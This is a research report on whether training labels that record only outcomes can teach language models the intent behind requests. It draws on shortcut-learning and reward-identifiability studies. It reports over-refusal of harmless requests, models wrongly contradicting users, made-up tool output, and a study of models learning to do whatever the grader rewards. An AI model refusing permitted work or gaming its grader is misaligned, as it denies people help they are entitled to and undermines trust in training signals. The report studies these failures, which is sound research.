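# Can a Model Learn a Request's Intent from Labels That Record Only Outcomes?

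## What would it mean for a model to learn intent?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Much of this further training relies on outcome labels, which record only the correct result for each example (refuse this request, answer that one, prefer this reply) and not the reason for it.

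For many requests, the reason has to do with intent, which is a person's purpose in making the request, as distinct from its wording. People can word the same intent in many ways. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) gives the example of a worried traveller who might ask for a faster way to Terminal B or how to get to the gate for flight 718. The traveller wants the same thing in both cases, though the two requests share few words.

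Developers want models to follow the purpose of a request. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, one of which is "faithfulness to human intent". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand human intentions. OpenAI wants this behaviour, but whether any training signal can produce it is an open question, and the difficulty appears even in very simple examples.

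### The house and the balloon

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, compare "How do I blow up a house?" with "How do I blow up a balloon?" The questions differ only in their last word, but a sensible labeller marks the house question "refuse" and the balloon question "answer".

The label depends on what the person is trying to do, not on the word "house". A model should help someone who asks how to blow up a photo of a house, and it should refuse someone who asks how to blow up a bus. A reader works out the purpose from the verb and the object together, along with some knowledge of what people do with such objects. In a collection of dangerous requests, the phrase "blow up" will appear mostly next to buildings and vehicles, so it will predict refusal very well without being the reason for it.

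The phrase "blow up" is a surface feature, a property of the text, such as a word, format or sentence pattern, that can change while the intent stays the same. "Refuse whenever the prompt contains 'blow up'" is a shortcut, a rule that relies on surface features, fits the training labels, and fails when the correlation between those features and the labels changes. If no training prompt uses "blow up" to mean "inflate", this rule makes no mistakes on the training data.

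Real models pick up rules of this sort. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on responses to harmful prompts that opened with a stock refusal and then explained it. That model refused both questions, and advised the balloon enthusiast to "use caution when handling balloons". A further experiment used 256 harmful training prompts and five risky words: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. For each word, they built a training set in which the response opened with the stock refusal only if the prompt contained that word. Responses to the other harmful prompts explained the danger without the stock refusal. They then asked each model 50 harmless questions per word. The model with the refusal tied to "shoot" complied with 72% of the harmless "shoot" questions, while the models with the refusal tied to other words complied with 88 to 90% of them. The result for "money"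 is less clear, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% in the targeted model but also fell to 42% in every other model, so most of that drop had nothing to do with the word.

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) called it "exaggerated safety" and wrote 250 harmless questions to detect it, along with 200 harmful counterparts that differed from them as little as possible. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of the harmless questions. In one reported case, Llama 2 refused to help a person who wanted to buy a can of coke. These scores describe models from 2023 and shouldn't be used to judge current ones, but the researchers' explanation is less dated. They thought the models had become too sensitive to particular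 words, probably because those words seldom had a harmless sense in the training data. They couldn't check this because Meta had not published the data.

More test questions of the same kind as the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the correlation holds in those too. Revealing it takes out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source or pattern than the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: going by shape, going by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new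 pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location. This is a case of underspecification, where several different rules fit the training data equally well, and there is a general proof of it.

### What each kind of training records

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides training after pretraining into three methods. Each uses a different signal, and how much information that signal carries matters here.

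Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on example inputs paired with target responses. It raises the probability that the model gives to each target token after the prompt and the tokens before it. If the target for the house question is a one-line apology and refusal, that line is the whole signal. It contains nothing about houses or explosives, and the same line could answer a question about counterfeiting money.

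Preference training starts from comparisons. A person, or another model, looks at two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers commonly use these marks to train a reward model, which gives every reply a score. In the standard version, due to Bradley and Terry, the probability that reply A beats reply B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores so that the marked winners become probable winners, and the developers then push the language model towards replies that score highly. Each comparison contributes one bit. One annotator may prefer a reply because it grasps what the asker wanted, and another may prefer it because it is longer, and they leave the same mark. Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known troubles of the method.

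In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, receives a number for each, and becomes more likely to produce replies like the ones with high numbers. The number can come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Lambert treats the use of automatic checks as a separate method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A passed check records only that the answer was correct, not how the model reached it. Few requests come with a program that can check whether the model understood their purpose.

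Lambert holds that preference training generalises far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning does, and suggests, as an intuition, that this is because it works on whole replies and also marks what to avoid. That may well be right, but the labels still don't record why one reply was preferred. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a finer-grained reward for GPT-5. It penalises replies that violate safety policy, more heavily for worse violations, and scores safe replies for helpfulness. This gives the model more to learn from than a choice between complying and refusing, but the score still doesn't include the reason behind it.

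### The requester's purpose and the dataset maker's rule

"The model learned what was intended" can mean that the model tracks the intent of the person making the request, or that it learned the intended rule, which is the rule the dataset's makers wanted it to learn.

The star and moon experiment has an intended rule (go by shape) even though nobody makes a request, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". With the house and the balloon, the intended rule presumably does refer to the requester's purpose, but many safety rules don't. A developer may want a model to withhold instructions for making a nerve agent from everyone, including a chemist with a good reason for asking. A model that learned this rule perfectly would ignore the requester's intent, as the developer wanted. OpenAI's revised Spec allows for both kinds of rule.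 Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes firm safety boundaries alongside new guidance on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend.

Much of the best evidence comes from experiments in which the rule the model was meant to learn had nothing to do with anyone's purpose. These experiments still bear on intent because in both cases the learner receives an input and an outcome label but is not told what determined the label. If labels could not make a network rely on shape rather than location when the shape was clearly visible, there is no guarantee that they will make a model rely on a request's purpose rather than its phrasing.

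The analogy is imperfect in two ways. A pretrained language model may do better than the small network did, because it has already learned a lot about people and what they usually want, while the network started with no information about stars. But it may also do worse, because the text of a request may contain no sign of its purpose, whereas the picture always contains the shape. Success at recovering an intended rule is therefore weaker evidence that a model can learn intent than one might hope.

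### Recognition, dependence and transfer

Saying that a model has learned intent could mean at least three things, and a model can meet one of them without meeting the others.

The weakest sense is recognition, which means the model can state the intent when asked. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that handle several kinds of input from the user's point of view, includes a request about secretly recording another person. Google's Gemini correctly identified the harmful intent, the target and the consequence for privacy, but then suggested hiding the camera "among the potted plants". Across all the models, refusals were more common when the model had understood the harm, but models still refused only 50.2% of those requests, compared with 24.4% of the rest.

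A model meets a stronger standard, dependence, when its behaviour changes because its estimate of the intent changes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) tests this using a direction in the model's internal activity that runs from adversarial to benign users. A user's position along that direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Editing the position changed the refusal rate, but editing unrelated attributes of the user did not. The refusal rate levelled off before it reached zero, so the content of the request mattered too.

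This is good evidence that refusal depends on inferred intent, but not that the inference is accurate. A model that inferred hostility from the phrase "blow up", and refused users it classed as hostile, would pass the same test and still refuse the person who wants to blow up a balloon.

The dependence on intent therefore has to transfer across changes of wording, topic and setting. Kunievsky and Evans formalize part of this requirement. They consider all the responses a model might give to a prompt, with their probabilities. The model comprehends intent if prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of responses (consistency) and prompts with different intents produce different distributions (sensitivity). A model that gives the same stock refusal to both the house request and the balloon request fails on sensitivity. A model that explains how to blow up a balloon but refuses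 to answer "What's the way to blow a balloon up?" fails on consistency.

Exact equality is unrealistic in practice, so the researchers measured how much of the variation in a model's answers was due to intent, how much to wording and how much to everything else. They used 24 estimation questions on subjects such as transport and personal finance. Each came in 12 versions with different intents, made by changing a key value such as the income in a tax question, and in 10 wordings, made by translating the question through a chain of languages and back into English. Five open models from the Llama and Gemma families answered each version 25 times. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models and about 50% in the larger three. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, so the effect of size was not simply a better grasp of the purpose.

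The test is too easy for this report in some respects. Changing the income in a tax question changes what the person wants to know, which is different from why they want to know it. The definition also assigns exactly one intent to each prompt, so it can't account for two people who type the same words for different purposes. And it ignores correctness by design, so a model that was wrong in the same way under every wording could pass. As a standard for training, transfer has to include getting the answer right, and it has to cover new topics and settings as well as new wordings. The rest of this report applies that standard to every method. A model falls short if it only names the intent, or acts on it only in prompts like those it trained on.

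### What could be added to the label

The baseline is training on outcome labels alone. Adding contrast pairs might improve on it. A contrast pair is two nearly identical inputs with different correct labels, like the house and the balloon, so the model can't use the words they share to tell which label is correct. Training on reasons, given as highlighted text or a written explanation, might also help, either alongside the labels or in place of them.

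The remaining candidate is data from several environments, meaning sources in which some causal mechanisms differ while others stay fixed. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to guess from how common pneumonia was there. That strategy works when the scans are pooled. A method that keeps each hospital's scans separate can look for signs of disease that mean the same thing at every hospital, which rules out the token.

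All of these signals depend on evidence of intent in the request or its context. The wording of the house question reveals the purpose, and in other cases an earlier message or a stated occupation does. Some requests come with no such evidence. In OpenAI's example, a person asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. That person could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. If all three type the same sentence and nothing else, no label on that sentence can teach a model to tell them apart. What training can usefully teach in such cases is a different problem.

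## Why do outcome labels fail to single out intent?

Suppose the phrase "blow up" appears in every harmful training request and in no harmless one. A rule of refusing because of the phrase then gives the same outputs on those requests as a rule of refusing because of the purpose. The training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, depends only on the model's outputs and the labels, so it is the same for both rules, and the labels provide no grounds for choosing between them. The same is true of scores on held-out examples from the same source and of rewards in reinforcement learning, because these also depend only on the model's outputs.

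Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up a tie like this in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. Each of their 200 training examples consists of two numbers and an answer. The first number is always two less than the answer and the second is always two more, so "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" are both right every time. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these examples and then tested it on pairs where the rules disagree. For 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule on 65.3% of the test items and the second on 34.7%. Every answer therefore matched one of the two rules, so the model had learned the arithmetic, but the training examples had not determined which number to apply it to.

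### When the rules agree on most examples

Perfect agreement is rare in real data, so a training set will probably contain a few examples like the balloon request, which count against relying on the phrase alone. But a model can also combine the phrase with its reading of the purpose, and this combination can fit the training data better than the intended rule does.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) presents a small mathematical model that lets us work this out exactly. It was built to study edited training examples, but it's also useful without the edits. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and +1 can stand for "refuse". A robust feature has the same relationship to the label everywhere, while a spurious feature's relationship to the label can change outside the training data. Let the robust feature x_r be the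 model's reading of the request's purpose, and let the spurious feature x_s be a surface feature such as a phrase. Given y, the two features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean y and variance 1. Both are noisy, so a request that the model ought to refuse usually has a positive x_r, but not always.

Least squares chooses the weights that bring w_r·x_r + w_s·x_s as close as possible to y, measured by the average squared error. The best weights satisfy Cov(x, x)·w = Cov(x, y). Each feature is y plus independent noise. Since y has variance 1 and the noise has variance 1, each feature has variance 2. The features have covariance 1 with each other and with the label, because y is all they share. This gives two equations:

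2w_r + w_s = 1

w_r + 2w_s = 1

The solution is w_r = w_s = 1/3. The fitted rule gives the phrase exactly as much weight as the purpose.

This rule predicts "refuse" when x_r + x_s is positive. When the label is +1, the sum has mean 2 and variance 2, so its mean is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 standard deviations above zero. The sum is normal, so it is positive 92% of the time, and by symmetry the accuracy is the same when the label is −1. The robust feature alone has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it gives the right sign 84% of the time. Using the phrase raises accuracy by eight percentage points and reduces the average squared error from 1/2 to 1/3.

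Suppose the correlation reverses, so that x_s has mean −y. The sum then has mean zero whatever the label is, and the accuracy of the rule that uses both features falls to 50%. The robust rule stays at 84% because it uses only x_r, which has not changed. If the correlation merely disappears, so that x_s is pure noise with variance 1, the sum has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41 when the label is +1. The rule that uses both features then reaches 76% accuracy, still below the 84% achieved by ignoring the phrase.

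| Rule | Correlation as in training | Correlation gone | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, equal weights | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Robust feature alone | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The calculation already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would only make the estimate of 1/3 more precise. In this case the labels do favour one of the two rules, but it is the wrong one.

Gao and colleagues found a similar drop in a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to choose among five diagnoses for synthetic patients. Some of the case notes included an early suggestion with no clinical evidence behind it, and in training that suggestion was correct 70% of the time. The fine-tuned model chose the right diagnosis for 65.8% of test notes without a suggestion, but only 37.0% when the same notes contained a misleading one.

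Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correlated feature in the same way. In a simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. Some actions also had a separate trait, which became more common during training when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If annotators tend to prefer replies that show an understanding of the request's purpose, and those replies also tend to be long, then training will make replies longer too.

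### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish these two kinds of failure. They call a failure structural when the shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution, as in the linear model above. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. The usual remedy for a structural failure is different data. In an underspecified case, a good model may already be among those the procedure could return, but the held-out score can't distinguish it from the others.

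Training the same model several times with different random seeds helps to distinguish a structural failure from underspecification. If the failure is structural, the copies should all have roughly the same defect. If the problem is underspecification, they will do equally well on ordinary test data but differ on data from other sources.

One of their examples is forecasting an epidemic from its early weeks. In the standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data show this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 1.2 with D = 1 day both give growth of 0.2 per day, so nobody could distinguish the two epidemics using even perfect early case counts. But the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%.

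D'Amour and colleagues used real genetic data to build 1,000 predictors of eye pressure. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another, so each predictor used a different selection. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British test subjects. Their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and it was only weakly correlated with their performance on the British subjects (rank correlation 0.135).

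The linear model shows how a random seed can matter so much. Suppose x_s equals x_r in every training example. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1/2 then fits equally well. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, changes both by the same amount at each step because the features are identical, so the difference between the weights stays at its starting value. If the correlation then reverses, so that x_s = −x_r, the prediction becomes (w_r − w_s)·x_r, and its sign depends on that starting difference. A model that started with slightly more weight on the purpose gets 84% right, and one that started with slightly more weight on the phrase gets 16%.

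### Inferring goals from behaviour

An intent is a kind of goal, and a separate body of theory covers how much a learner can infer about people's goals from their actions or stated preferences. This theory usually represents goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step a person might take.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible after a learner has seen unlimited data of various kinds. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding a bonus for entering a state and taking it back when the person leaves changes no decision. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), economists proved in 2002 that, in a standard version of the problem, this kind of ambiguity is the only kind left once the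 environment and the person's discounting of the future are known.

The ambiguity is worse in Skalse and colleagues' more general setting, where the reward can depend on how an action turns out. Suppose a courier takes a route that ends at the right house half the time and the wrong house half the time. The route's average reward is 1/2 whether the courier gets 1 for the right house and 0 for the wrong one, or the reverse, so we can't tell from the choice of route which house the courier hoped to reach. But in a town where the same route leads to the right house 90% of the time, its average reward is 0.9 under the first reward function and 0.1 under the second.

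Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learner infers rewards from demonstrations in one environment and uses them in another, the demonstrations place essentially no constraint on the value of any action whose consequences differ between the two environments. This matters for the standard of transfer because a model may fit everything a person did in familiar settings and still have no basis for inferring their goal in a new one.

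The theorems assume a finite environment that the learner can observe fully, unlimited data, and a person who behaves exactly as the learner's model of them predicts. These assumptions mostly make the learner's task easier, so relaxing them wouldn't remove the ambiguity. However, most of the ambiguity does no harm if the environment stays the same and the aim is only to act optimally in it. Pairwise comparisons can also reveal much more than demonstrations. If annotators compare every possible stretch of behaviour with every other, and their mistakes follow a formula like Bradley and Terry's, their choices determine the reward for everything that can happen.

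This apparent support for preference training depends mostly on the assumption that annotators have compared every possible pair, including the pairs that separate the phrase from the purpose. A real preference dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible pairs and may well leave out the ones that separate the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the learner knows how the person turns goals into actions. They call this process a planner, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the person's behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is.

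The wording of a request is behaviour in this sense. Someone who types "How do I blow up a house?" may want to destroy a building and have worded the question clearly, or may want to inflate a house-shaped bouncy castle and have worded it badly. The text alone doesn't favour either explanation without some assumption about how people word things.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as a person who wants nothing and acts by fixed habit. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and systematically fails to get it. These results assume complete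 knowledge of the behaviour and the environment, and a "reasonable" programming language. They also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones.

They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People infer each other's intentions all the time and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the observed behaviour. A learner needs some of those assumptions too. (Researchers have proved related impossibility results about recovering hidden variables from raw data, and the way around those is also to add assumptions or different data.)

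### Training is not neutral between the rules

A model may still learn the intended rule even though the labels don't require it, because training doesn't pick at random from all the rules that fit. A language model is trained on a great deal of text in which people explain what they and others are trying to do. It could easily have learned from that text the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs, and it may learn to refuse based on a request's purpose more readily than based on a phrase. There is evidence for this argument.

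The linear model supports this too. If pretraining makes the purpose much easier to read, so that the variance of x_r given the label is 0.1 instead of 1, least squares gives a weight of 5/6 to the purpose and 1/12 to the phrase. Accuracy is still 99.7% when the correlation reverses. A learner that can already read the purpose has little to gain from the phrase. The difficulty returns for requests whose purpose is hard to read, where the phrase is most useful during training.

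*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reported that the language model RoBERTa acquires a preference for linguistic generalisations during pretraining, though only "eventually". *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes an attempt to control such preferences. The researchers continued the pretraining of a partly trained version of OLMo3-32B, an open model, on different selections of documents. Data that had earlier encouraged pattern-matching moved the model steadily in that direction, while data that had encouraged generalisation had the opposite effect. With randomly chosen data, the model kept switching between the two. The experiment was preliminary and used a single test to choose the data, but it suggests that developers can influence these preferences.

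A leaning that comes from pretraining can also depend on chance. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned all the models to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. They tested whether the models could also calculate the angle when the four cities came from both groups.

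The models' pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, and the median model got 89% of new examples of the kind it had trained on right. On mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Just two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, so a low loss was little help in finding them. Changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

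Yang and Park traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. When they trained two poor models to match a good model's internal representation, accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%. Training the same two models to match the good model's outputs left them at about 7%. The task labels were the same throughout, so something other than the labels determined how the models generalised. These are tiny models trained on a narrow task, and a large language model may depend less on its random seed. Still, if tendencies from pretraining are what make a model follow intent, a developer can't assume from good scores that a model has the right ones.

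Varied training data favours the intended rule over shortcuts, but it also favours any other rule that works across all the data. A few balloons are enough to break an exact tie, and a shortcut that works in one dataset will often fail in the next. But "Work out what the grader will reward, and do that" agrees with every outcome label in every dataset, because the grader supplies the labels. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, presents a toy model in which more varied reinforcement learning makes this strategy more likely to emerge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested for it in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers expected later versions to be more sensitive to their beliefs about the grader, since earlier work had found that reasoning about the grader increased over the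 same run.

### What could tip the choice

If several rules fit the labels, extra information in the training signal or a bias the model already has must determine which one it learns. The extra information has to address the right ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a reward model that gives each reply an average score and a spread, to allow for disagreement among annotators. Pairwise preferences can't determine both, because doubling every score and every spread predicts the same choices. Adding the probability that a reply exceeds each of two fixed quality thresholds gives two equations in two unknowns, which determine both. This fixes the scale of the scores but doesn't establish whether the annotators were rewarding length or a grasp of the request's purpose.

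Gao and colleagues kept the same 200 arithmetic examples but put a sentence before each one telling the model which number to use. This had very little effect. The model followed the stated rule on 54.2% of test items when the sentence named the first number and 51.6% when it named the second. They then changed the training loss to reward the model for giving the correct answer after a true statement of the rule and penalise it slightly for giving the same answer after a misleading one. With no statement present at test time, the model followed the first rule 96.3% of the time if training had stated that rule, and the second rule 100% of the time if training had stated that one. The labels were identical in both cases, so the difference came from the stated rule.

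The same method did less for the diagnosis task, where the shortcut had improved accuracy in training. It raised accuracy on notes with a misleading suggestion from 37.0% to 45.2%, still far below the 68.2% the model achieved without one. It seems much easier to teach a model the purpose when the labels fit the purpose and the shortcut equally well than when they favour the shortcut. How much a method has to add therefore depends on how strongly labels favour shortcuts in practice, and on how far pretrained models already favour the purpose.

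## What do models trained on outcome labels learn in practice?

Developers assemble a language model's training data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach something specific, such as writing code, solving mathematics problems or refusing certain requests. The people who build a coding dataset choose prompts that call for code. They may not notice that these prompts are also unusually formal, and they have little reason to check whether formal prompts in the other datasets call for code too. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training*, named for these separate chunks of data, that models learn such accidental patterns along with the intended behaviour. A target response shows that a behaviour was right for one prompt, but it rarely shows which prompts the behaviour would be wrong for.

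Their clearest cases come from Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which released all of its training data. In several training examples, the assistant declines to give technical details about the iPhone 13, presumably to teach the model not to reveal confidential information. The trained model refuses to answer a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Another 220 prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it, and Tülu 3 sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models as well. In both cases, the learned rule fits the training examples as well as the intended one does.

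### Searching for failures in commercial models

Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF to look for such failures in models whose training data is not public. Using it requires only sending prompts to the model and reading its replies. SURF starts with a user's description of a kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and a large pool of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions like "The query is in Russian".

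In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each written to fit up to five attributes from the pool. The target model answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and sets each attribute's weight to the total score of the kept prompts that used it. Suppose it keeps two prompts, scored 90 and 80. If both mention invoices but only the second is in Russian, "mentions invoices" gets a weight of 170 and "in Russian" gets 80, so the next round draws the invoice attribute about twice as often as the Russian one. The search usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds, and the researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel for each kind of failure.

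The table gives the percentage of 75 final prompts on which each model actually failed, for two of the five kinds of failure tested for.

| Model | Refused a harmless request | Wrongly contradicted the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% |
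| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% |

An ordinary user would not see these rates, because the search went through tens of thousands of prompts and kept the worst. A rate of 100% means that the search found 75 different ways to make the model fail. A low rate is ambiguous, because the model may be robust or the search may have missed the prompts that make it fail. All the commercial models in the table now have successors.

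Still, the failures persisted when the prompts were reworded. The researchers took the top 45 prompts from each search, reworded each one 20 times, and sampled 100 replies to every rewording. On average, the models failed in tens of percent of replies, only slightly less often than with the original wording. The exception was a search for needless mathematics, which had found few failures to begin with. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models made the failures much rarer but did not eliminate them.

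In several of the cases, the model seems to have misread the user's intent. Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine function called "purchaseVoucher", modelled on one that lists invoices, and warned the user about manipulating payment systems. A user told Opus 4.5 about accidentally locking a son in his room while the son's friend cried, and the model answered as though this were an "amusing little riddle". The requests resembled fraud and riddles in their vocabulary or form, but a human reader could easily have understood their purpose.

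Whether Haiku 4.5 rejects a correct sum can depend on the exact wording of the question. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The researchers tried many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku said no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They saw no clear pattern in which wordings produced the error. This is a failure of consistency in Kunievsky and Evans's sense, because both questions have the same intent. But testing different wordings can't establish which training examples, if any, are responsible.

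### Tracing a failure back to the data

Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, to search Tülu 3's public training data for the responsible examples. A language model first writes ten short attributes for each training prompt and ten for each response. TURF then groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same attribute.

Given a bad reply, one judge model lists ten attributes of the reply, and another picks those most responsible for the failure. The first judge isn't shown the complaint, because a judge that sees it tends just to restate it. TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how many of the corresponding prompts fall into each cluster. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt that belongs to the most common cluster.

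Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. TURF traced this to elaborate vocabulary, which appeared in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

These habits can also lower accuracy. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. In the same dataset, 65% of responses use a Python package for algebra, which Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary word problems but kept the problems the same, the model used the package 50% more often, made up the package's output, and got more answers wrong. In another test, they rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of a dataset that teaches short yes-or-no answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70%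 shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which wasn't trained on that dataset, hardly changed.

### The invention questions

Murray and colleagues changed the training data and retrained the model to test whether the data caused its behaviour, because a correlation between the two doesn't establish causation.

About 11,000 of Tülu 3's training prompts come from a dataset that trains the model to correct mistaken users. Roughly 250 of these ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent. For example, the response to "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" is that Watt did not invent it. The intended rule is to reject false claims, but "reject any question of the form 'When did X invent Y?'" also fits all 250 examples. Tülu 3 learned something close to this second rule. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that Franklin did not invent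 the lightning rod. The 250 or so examples that led to this make up less than 0.03% of the 940,000 in the full training set.

The researchers trained a series of models on different numbers of questions containing false claims about inventions, which the target responses rejected, and questions containing true ones, which the target responses answered normally. Removing false questions or adding true ones made models reject true claims less often. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, as intended. Models trained without the rest of the pushback dataset also rejected true claims less often, so the habit of contradicting people came partly from examples unrelated to inventions.

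This is strong evidence that the labels caused the error, rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. The underlying model, Llama 3.1, was almost certainly pretrained on text about Franklin and the lightning rod. It could have used that knowledge to apply the intended rule, but fine-tuning didn't make it do so. Adding true claims worked because it gave questions of the same form different correct answers, which is also the idea behind contrast pairs. However, the experiment tested only supervised fine-tuning on one narrow format. A model that has learned to check claims about inventions may still reject true claims of another kind.

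How often a model repeats a habit also seems to depend on how common it is in the training data. In more than 100,000 of Tülu 3's training examples, a two-part mathematics question is paired with a response that ends with a phrase expressing hope that the answer is correct. Models trained on a mix of these examples and copies without the phrase used it less often, and models trained entirely without it never used it. So the models didn't settle on one rule and apply it everywhere, and a developer who adds a few counterexamples to a large biased dataset will probably weaken the habit without removing it.

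### Detectors of harmful requests

Some developers train a separate classifier to detect harmful requests instead of relying on the model to refuse them. One kind that needs little compute is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as its input. Developers hope that this activity already encodes whether a request is harmful, so that the probe only has to locate that information.

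*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe was a standard classifier, trained on a model's internal state at the last token of a prompt to separate harmful prompts in one dataset from harmless prompts in another. The probes classified new prompts from the same two datasets with 98.8% to 100% accuracy.

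The probes' accuracy fell sharply on harmful prompts from other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B caught 0.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection and 0.4% of those in AdvBench. The highest detection rate for any model on either collection was 43.4%. Accuracy on an unfamiliar set of harmless prompts stayed between 79% and 95%. These figures suggest that the probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, regardless of their content.

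A classifier can score highly on familiar sources using only counts of words and short phrases. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on these counts, with no access to a language model's internal state, and the classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A probe's score of 98% is therefore no evidence that it learned anything deeper than wording, though this result doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

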